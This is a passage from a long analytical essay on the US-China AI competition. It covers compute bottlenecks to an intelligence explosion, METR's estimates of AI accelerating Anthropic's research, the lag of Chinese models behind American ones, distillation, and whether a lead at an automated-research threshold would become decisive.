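The other serious objection is that export controls might fail after the United States had slowed down. If China tripled its research compute while American laboratories stayed at China's old level, China would be moving about 1.7 times as fast as they were. The United States could respond quickly because it would already own the chips and would only have to move them from other work. But it would first have to notice China's increase, and smuggled chips are hard to count. The square-root relationship between compute and research speed makes this uncertainty a little less serious. Estimates of China's total stock range from 1.6 to 2.9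 million H100 equivalents, which is a factor of 1.8 in chips but only about 1.35 in speed.

Parrack also considers what would happen if the United States lost its lead by accident. If it fell six months behind and then returned to full speed, at 1.9 times the rival's pace, it would catch up in about seven months, provided that nothing irreversible had happened in between. Someone who believes in a decisive threshold would worry that the rival could cross it before the United States caught up.

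Parrack's plan still requires the United States to buy the chips early, but as a reserve that lets the leader be careful. Anyone who finds this convincing has a reason to support heavy spending on compute while opposing its use in a race.

### Would a shortage of experiments stop a takeoff?

The fastest takeoff scenarios in the literature don't require new chips. AI systems improve the algorithms, the better algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems and more capable ones, and progress speeds up for as long as this cycle continues. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to be tested, so even a million excellent AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute to run their experiments.

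Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, turned this into a question that data might answer. In their model,

growth in A per unit of time = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labour and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones, and λ again allows for duplication. The function F combines chips and labour into research effort. Once AI can replace human researchers, labour becomes

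L = H + A × (inference compute) ÷ c

where H is the human staff and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher with the original algorithms. As A rises, the same chips run more researchers.

The conditions for explosive growth depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for missing chips by choosing and designing experiments better. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ to be greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. When σ is below 1, extra labour soon stops helping because compute limits the number of experiments. Explosive growth then requires φ to be greater than 1. That would mean progress explodes even with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

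To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute got much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, they were substituting chips for people. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which is well above 1. A 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with roughly a 26 per cent rise in compute per employee.

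Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption to allow for the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the latest models, which keep growing. Such experiments became more expensive over the decade even though each operation became cheaper. When they measured research compute by the number of these experiments it could support, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

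The same data give opposite answers depending on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are also thin, with only 27 observations of four companies. Wages and headcounts are partly guesswork, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year is very different, with final runs taking less than a tenth of the total, though the two sources may have separated research from training differently.

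The method depends on changes over time, so a constant error would do little harm, but the ratio probably did change. Assuming a fixed ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and the second estimate is about that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The first estimate is somewhat better founded, but neither would persuade someone who already held the opposite view.

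The evidence that some methods work best in large models makes a takeoff without new chips less likely. Davidson, who also works at Forethought, explains why with a ratio that many models of takeoff use:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each round of improvement produces a bigger one, but if it is below 1, progress gradually stops. Some past efficiency gains came from bigger training runs. A takeoff with a fixed stock of chips would not have that source of gains, so r would be lower than past data suggest.

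Davidson thinks the difference is small, but his own hypothetical example suggests more caution. In it, the gain shrinks from 3.3 times to 2.5 times, a drop of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, and r falls by the same proportion. That changes little if r drops from 2 to 1.5, but if it drops from 1.2 to 0.9, the takeoff would not happen. Nobody outside the companies knows r that precisely, so even a modest correction could change whether to expect a takeoff.

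Experiments are not the only thing that might run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, also lists human labour, data, and the compute needed for training and for running AI researchers. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them wrote that the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is not overwhelming and that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute drives algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, and a takeoff on software alone cannot happen. Because this result follows from the model's assumption, it can't settle whether such a takeoff is possible.

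Each outcome supports only part of the case for early investment. If experiments are the bottleneck, the country with the most chips keeps its advantage, but progress is more gradual and a latecomer has time to build. If labour can replace experiments, the threshold could be sudden and dramatic. Existing chips would then matter because they run the first AI researchers, but a rival that obtained the same model could also make a lot of progress with few chips. Anyone who predicts both a sudden takeoff and a permanent advantage for the biggest owner of chips needs to explain why the rival won't get the model.

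### What have the laboratories seen so far?

The best public evidence comes from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

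METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. The speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes models from every developer. METR's possible explanations for the difference were that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for tests than other companies' models. The index also covers tasks with clear answers, and a model can improve much more at those than at research.

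Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and METR adds that much of the hidden evidence could be read in more than one way. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which may be the assessment's most important finding for the dispute about experiments. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

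METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its assessment was less reassuring than the company's own public account. In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document put the figure just below two and said that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

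If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because progress also depends on inputs other than their work. Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through bigger training runs. If the runs did not speed up, algorithmic progress had to become more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
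2. Algorithmic progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. To sustain the pace, the increase in labour may now have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits the calculation surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. In a July research note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research and development as a whole. Greenblatt's exponents give the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

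Research compute could close part of the gap between 3.5 and 10. Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's supply of experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before, then with Greenblatt's exponents, labour alone would have to rise 5.3-fold to explain it. If research compute is also double what the old trend would have supplied, labour has to rise only threefold.

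Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the purchase, but the chips directly produced the gains. The distinction matters greatly to a country with few chips. On Tadepalli's account, such a country could have the same AI systems as Anthropic and still get well under the full speed-up, because it couldn't run the experiments. Tadepalli also concludes that regulators who limit research compute would slow the acceleration more than one would expect from METR's figures.

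AI's contribution also varies a lot between kinds of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. Later in November, METR published tests of both in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models kept improving quickly at tasks whose results a computer can check. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

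Such gaps could become the bottleneck. If research needs every kind of task and people must still do a few of them, progress depends on how fast people can do those few, however many chips the laboratory owns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore distinguishes two ways better AI helps, by getting more research out of each chip and by reducing the number of tasks that only people can do. More compute supplies the first directly, but it helps with the second only if it leads to more capable models. It may be hard to train models to choose good research questions, because nobody can tell for months whether a choice was right.

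Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, the technology site Decrypt reported. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

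Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. An index tracked over time is better evidence than a remark in an interview, but the remark came later, and AI could have become much more useful to DeepMind's researchers in the weeks between. Anthropic may also have sped up its research with AI before DeepMind did. If so, two companies with large stocks of chips got quite different amounts of acceleration from AI in the same year, and the number of chips did not explain the difference.

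## How have Chinese developers stayed close with about a tenth of the compute?

The largest Chinese AI developers have on average about a tenth as much compute as the largest American ones, but their best models are only a few months behind American ones. The frontier moves so fast that a developer with a tenth of the compute and the same methods could be less than a year behind anyway. This makes the short lag weaker evidence than it seems for the people who often cite it to question whether chips matter.

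### How long is the lag?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Most other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time between the release of each open model's weights and the release of the first public closed model that had scored at least as well on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The blogger yaroslavvb did much the same with another of the firm's indices in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. *How far behind are open models?* separates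 public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Britain's AI Security Institute measures the lag on hacking tasks alone, and repeats its July estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
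| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | 9.8 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, mid-2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months |
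| AISI | Open and closed models on hacking tasks, July 2026 | 4–7 months |

The shortest lags are those measured just after a Chinese developer releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better model. But Moonshot had already been selling access to the model for 12 days before it published the weights, and measuring the lag at the start of sales would give 52 days.

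Two models also rarely get exactly the same score. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that comparing a Chinese model with the next American model above it understates the lag, while using the next model below overstates it. Raschka's method uses the model above.

The gap in months can shrink even as the gap in ability grows. Since January 2026, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of four months, which corresponded to a gap of eight index points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured after the first reasoning models appeared, eight points would take about seven months. Frontier progress had probably sped up, so American models gained those eight points in less time.

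All these estimates leave out unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored about seven points higher than its best public one on the company's own version of the index. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, but outsiders know even less about those. Internal models matter most in a contest over automated research because they are the ones a laboratory can use in its own research.

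### Why the gap can be larger in use

Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that in July 2026, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the smallest on record.

Percentages like this are hard to interpret because most tests contain many questions that every good model gets right. If 90 questions out of 100 are easy for both models, and one model answers all ten of the hard questions while the other answers five, their scores are 100 and 95, even though the first model answered twice as many hard questions.

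Artificial Analysis revised its main index at the end of October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked much lower on the new version. On the old one it scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The new version has more software engineering, scientific research and difficult reasoning, and more questions that developers haven't seen. Kimi scored 47 on it, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and came 12th. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the new tests are fairer and reveal a gap that the old ones hid. Part of the drop in rank may be due to newer American models.

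Records of real work show a similar pattern. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. But *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro came 13th on Agent Arena, though it was still the best open model there. Agent Arena ranks models by users' praise, complaints and corrections during real work, and K3.1 Pro's ranking drew on more than 17,500 sessions.

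American and British government testers found an even larger gap in hacking (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). That same month, Britain's AISI estimated that open models were only four to seven months behind in hacking. Both findings can be right, because American models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking that spring. When progress is that fast, a model a few months behind can usually fail at tasks the leading models usually complete.

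In ordinary business use, the difference between Chinese and American models is often small. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how firms use AI, says models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.2 handle about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the American price (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). That helps China compete for adoption. The case for early investment depends more on the remaining quarter of tasks, because American models still have an advantage on the most complex ones, according to Kanitkar, and AI research is closer to those.

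### What should a tenfold compute gap cost in time?

Suppose that two countries use the same methods, that the leader's effective compute grows g-fold each year, and that the follower always has 1/R as much. After t years they have:

leader: E₀ × g^t

follower: E₀ × g^t ÷ R

The follower has reached the leader's level of L years earlier if g^L = R, so

L = ln R ÷ ln g

If the gap is tenfold and each year compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve sixfold, g is 24 and the lag is 0.72 years, or just under nine months. The table gives the lag in months for other growth rates. The columns for R = 5 and R = 50 match OpenAI's advantage over ByteDance's Seed and over DeepSeek, respectively.

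| Growth each year | g | R = 5 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms threefold, training compute flat | 3 | 18 | 25 | 43 |
| Algorithms sixfold, training compute flat | 6 | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Algorithms threefold, training compute fivefold | 15 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Algorithms sixfold, training compute fourfold | 24 | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Compute can therefore matter a great deal even when the lag is short. The follower in this calculation has no special talent for efficiency. It trails because it has fewer chips, but only by months because the leader was using a tenth of today's effective compute not long ago.

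It is unclear which row applies. The fivefold figure is the average since 2020, and Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models suggests that growth in final runs may have slowed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of its estimate for Grok 3, which xAI had released six months earlier. If final runs have stopped growing, the first two rows apply and a tenfold compute gap should mean a lag of 15 to 25 months.

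Most measured lags are shorter than the nine months in the most favourable row. Only the lag on private tests, eight to ten months, fits that figure well. So compute and shared methods can explain why the lag is months instead of years, but something else has probably helped Chinese developers too.

The lag between individual models is also shorter than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as many operations to train as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. With g between 15 and 24, that ratio implies a lag of 10 to 12 months. But OpenAI's o3, which scored higher on the index than Kimi K2 Thinking, came out less than seven months before it.

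The formula does worse at ranking Chinese laboratories. Seed has ten times as much compute as DeepSeek, so it should be well ahead. But the smallest gap yaroslavvb recorded, 2.2 months, is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Moonshot has the highest-ranked Chinese model on the revised Artificial Analysis index.

The formula assumes that ability depends only on effective compute, that the gap in training runs equals the gap in chips, and that new methods spread at once. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If American laboratories kept six months of algorithmic progress secret, with algorithms improving sixfold a year, the effective gap would grow from 10 to about 24 and the lag from nine months to twelve. Methods that work better at large scale also widen the effective gap. With the illustrative 18-fold gap from earlier, the lag would be about 11 months.

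The logarithm also means that widening a lead takes a much larger compute gap. With g at 24, doubling the gap adds only about two and a half months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic describes for 2028 would need an effective gap of 24 to 576 times, unless progress slowed or methods stopped spreading.

### Does scarcity breed invention?

Chinese developers would probably prefer the explanation that a shortage of chips has made them more efficient. If it is right, they should get more out of each operation than American developers do and stay close even without access to American models.

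Plenty of evidence points to Chinese developers' ingenuity. As a language model works through a long document, it stores intermediate results for each fragment of text so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, called the key-value cache, takes up a lot of expensive memory. DeepSeek's first model needed 389 gigabytes for a million fragments, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 0.89 gigabytes, about 437 times less, according to *The AI Race Just Got Awkward* (2026), an anonymous blog post on insufferable.dev. DeepSeek did this by compressing the stored results, reusing them between layers of the model and storing them with fewer digits.

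Moonshot has saved compute in a similar way. Its K3.1 Pro model has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them at a time, less than 4 per cent. Some of its layers also compare each fragment of text with only some of the others. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had cut the complexity of such comparisons about tenfold and had found these methods because they had less compute.

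These savings help a laboratory serve more customers and run longer practice tasks on the same chips, but they do not reduce the compute for a whole training run by anything close to 437 times.

DeepSeek-V3 is a better test of overall efficiency. It matched GPT-4 in late 2024 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, as IAPS notes, partly because DeepSeek had better chips than OpenAI had used. Epoch AI's estimates imply that training V3 took about a sixth as many operations as training GPT-4. But V3 came out 21 months later, and if algorithms improved threefold a year, any developer could have expected to need about a seventh as many operations by then. DeepSeek was at least keeping up with the world's progress in algorithms, which is impressive for a laboratory of its size. It may have been somewhat ahead, since later versions of V3 scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but the difference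 in operations doesn't show that it was far ahead.

John Villasenor wrote in January 2025 that scarcity "fosters innovation", but he also expected China to eventually make its own leading chips and then have both plentiful compute and efficient algorithms. IAPS replies that when algorithms improve, developers with plenty of chips use the savings to train larger models and serve more people. If scarcity were a net advantage, more and more of the important ideas should also come from universities, which have very little compute, but IAPS says the opposite is happening.

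Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that an efficiency gain narrows the gap only if it helps the side with less compute more. If both sides adopt the same technique, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold. Small laboratories have one advantage. A risky idea that fails wastes far more money in a huge training run than in a modest one, so large developers may stick to methods they trust. But the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Large American developers also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

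DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American developers can use them. insufferable.dev accuses those developers of adopting DeepSeek's memory-saving techniques without acknowledgement. Prices suggest that any Chinese advantage in running costs may be shrinking, at least among top models. Moonshot charges the same for K3.1 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The history of the gap between US and Chinese models gives little support to the idea that more scarcity brings more progress. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, the gap on Epoch AI's index fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and then rose to about 9 points by November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 5 points. Scarcity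 has clearly influenced what Chinese researchers work on, but it is much harder to show that it has made them faster overall.

### How much do they take from American models?

Distillation should help most with abilities that a student model can learn from a teacher's answers. It should leave the student weaker on unfamiliar tests, and the lag should grow if the teacher's owner cuts off access.

The most valuable material is now a record of how the strong model works through a problem, rather than a list of correct answers. 祁 gives the example of a difficult software task, where the record would show how the model read the code, found the fault, ran tests and changed its plan after a failure. A developer can generate such records in bulk and train its own model on them.

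In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba. In September, American security agencies alleged that six Chinese companies had been buying American subscriptions in bulk and training on the outputs since 2024. They said this had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training cost, which it reported as $5.6 million. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. SCSP treats Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified, and accepts that test scores can't distinguish copied ability from Chinese engineering.

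Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but the evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an openly published American model, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of several methods behind that result. The size of the model being trained also limits what it can learn through distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

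A factor d for distillation can go into the lag formula:

L = ln(R ÷ d) ÷ ln g

If distillation triples the follower's effective compute (d = 3), a tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. With g at 24, that cuts the lag from nearly nine months to four and a half, which is close to several of the measured figures. The fit is only rough, though, because d could be 2 or 5 and other explanations would fit as well.

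*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a June 2026 essay, argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. It accepts that data from frontier models gives a new model a very good start at reasoning, but argues that this is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Reasoning models learn much of what they know by trial and error, and each developer has to build the practice tasks and pay for that training itself. Moonshot's latest model, K3.1 Pro, supports this argument. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), it uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning. With that change, Moonshot cut its lag at release from 95 days to 64.

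The number of alleged exchanges is also a poor guide to which laboratories do well. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax but only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from these exchanges. If DeepSeek's were about as long, it got around one billion tokens, less than the four billion that can be enough to distil a model like R1. Yet DeepSeek has been at least as close to the frontier as MiniMax. This is evidence against distillation as the whole explanation, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek, which may have used other American models or chosen its questions well.

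### Is the real compute gap smaller?

Chinese developers can use more chips than official Chinese purchases would suggest, because they rent data centres abroad and some buy smuggled hardware. Counting only legal chips inside China would therefore overstate the gap in compute. If a developer rents a third of its compute abroad, a count of its domestic chips would turn a true ratio of 10 to 1 into 15 to 1, though this would raise the predicted lag only from nine months to ten. The 10 to 1 estimate should already allow for most of this error, since it covers the compute developers can use wherever it is.

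How each side uses its chips may matter more. American companies have far more customers to serve, and OpenAI used about half of its compute for that in 2025. A Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights can leave much of this work to other companies, which run the model on their own machines. If an American developer uses half of its compute for research and training and a Chinese one uses 80 per cent, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a 6.3-fold gap in research and training compute, and the lag is about seven months. The effect would be much smaller for Anthropic, which puts a larger share into research and training.

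Chinese developers can also save their best chips for training. They often use domestic chips to run finished models but rarely to pretrain large ones, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026). Zhipu trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but this is still unusual. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes much of the reluctance to train on Chinese hardware to faulty and badly documented software.

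American laboratories also use some of their extra compute to repeat one another's secret experiments, while Chinese laboratories share more of their work. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, argues that open publication has let Chinese laboratories innovate close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute. Some people in the industry told aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and other laboratories close the remaining gap with their own later training, so one company's expensive pretraining supports several competitors.

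If this is right, Chinese models should cluster together, and a good idea at one laboratory should soon appear at the others. The recent results from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu fit that prediction. Sharing saves Chinese laboratories from duplicating work, but it can't give them an exclusive lead, because publication helps Americans too. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that some prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

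Followers also benefit from knowing what is possible. Within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, several other developers had built their own, in some cases with several times less training compute. A developer that can skip the leader's failed experiments should be able to put a larger share of its compute into final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in spending by MiniMax, Zhipu and OpenAI, but found the evidence inconclusive.

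### Would the gap widen if the borrowing stopped?

Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. His statement is significant because his company's models are often cited as proof that China is catching up, though a Chinese executive may also have reasons to stress the gap, such as winning support from investors or the state.

Epoch AI, which quotes Tang, expects the gap to narrow little over the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres on a scale that Chinese companies can't match. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts the lag at six to nine months. Wang once thought that China was better placed in the long run, but now gives more weight to the growing difference in compute and to Beijing's pressure on laboratories to buy domestic chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions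 are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as pressure on chips and distillation increases.

祁 is more worried about how American laboratories use their own models. Chinese developers used to learn more from Claude through distillation as it got stronger, so American progress also helped China catch up. If American companies block distillation while using their best models to speed up their own research, they will improve faster and less of that improvement will reach Chinese developers. 祁 says there isn't yet enough evidence that a lasting difference in speed has developed.

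Faster progress shortens the lag if everyone shares it, because g rises in the lag formula. If the leader keeps the progress to itself, the lag grows, because the follower's algorithms fall behind as well as its chips. Faster progress could therefore help or hurt China, depending on how well American laboratories keep secrets.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask what would happen if American laboratories deliberately slowed down. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would have less that was new to copy, and they might take much longer than the current lag to reach the frontier. A laboratory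 that is four months behind while following somebody else could need a year or more to cover the same ground alone.

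## Would reaching the threshold first settle the contest, and when might it come?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. A lead that short would settle little by itself, so the case for early investment holds only if the lead grows much larger at the threshold. Whether that would happen depends partly on which threshold people mean, because they use the word for at least three different things.

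In most versions of the argument, the threshold is AI that can automate AI research. In the AI Futures Project's forecast *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "superhuman AI researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the best human team in the world without AI.

Other people mean AI that matches experts in most kinds of work, which they often call AGI. This could come much later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best AI researchers within a couple of years. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to think that a model like GPT-6 can already do all office work, because such a model lacks basic learning abilities.

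The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most demanding meaning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". Nobody can detect such an advantage by testing a model, because it also depends on the rival's capabilities. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Likewise, an AI system that would overwhelm a country ten years behind might achieve little against a nuclear power four months behind.

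### From a research lead to national power

Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, observes that much thinking about AI policy takes it for granted that a big enough lead would let one actor disempower all the others, and asks by what concrete routes this could happen. For a country, the route would have to look something like this:

1. Its laboratories automate AI research before anyone else's.
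2. Their research speeds up so much that a lead of months becomes a wide gap in ability.
3. The new systems are good at things that matter to states, such as hacking, designing weapons and running factories.
4. The country puts them to use on a large scale.
5. Its rival cannot copy them, steal them, build an answer in time or deter their use.

If any step fails, the country still has a lead, but not a decisive one.

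The second step is the best known. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind describes a takeoff that produces about ten years of progress in six months on a fixed stock of chips. Erdil doubts that this will happen soon. If it did, a country seven months ahead, which is the average American lead, could complete the takeoff before its rival crossed the threshold. It would then be more than ten years ahead, measured at the earlier pace of progress.

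The leader would still be only seven months ahead in calendar time, though. A rival that went through the same burst seven months later would end up with the same abilities. The enormous lead is therefore temporary, and the leader would have to do something irreversible with it before the rival catches up.

A rival with fewer chips would go through the burst more slowly. The table shows how many months after the leader a rival would finish if the leader took six months. It uses the tenfold gap between the average large American and Chinese developers, and assumes that neither side's chip stock changes.

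| Rival's position | Starts seven months late | Steals the methods and starts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Same compute as the leader | 7 months | 0 months |
| A tenth of the compute, with research speed rising as its square root | 20 months | 13 months |
| A tenth of the compute, with research speed rising in proportion | 61 months | 54 months |

The bottom row is the most favourable case for early investment, and it rests on the optimistic assumption that chips can run any number of useful AI researchers without duplicated work. The middle row uses a rough estimate that seemed too generous to the leader when applied to the past. Still, the table shows why chips could matter more after the threshold than before it. A rival that stole the finished model would erase the leader's head start, but with a tenth of the chips it could run only a tenth as many copies.

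### Why the lead might not grow, or might not last

Progress may speed up without an explosive burst. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that models will be superhuman at the engineering behind large clusters of chips within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then matter more relative to good execution, and a latecomer with good ideas could stay in the contest.

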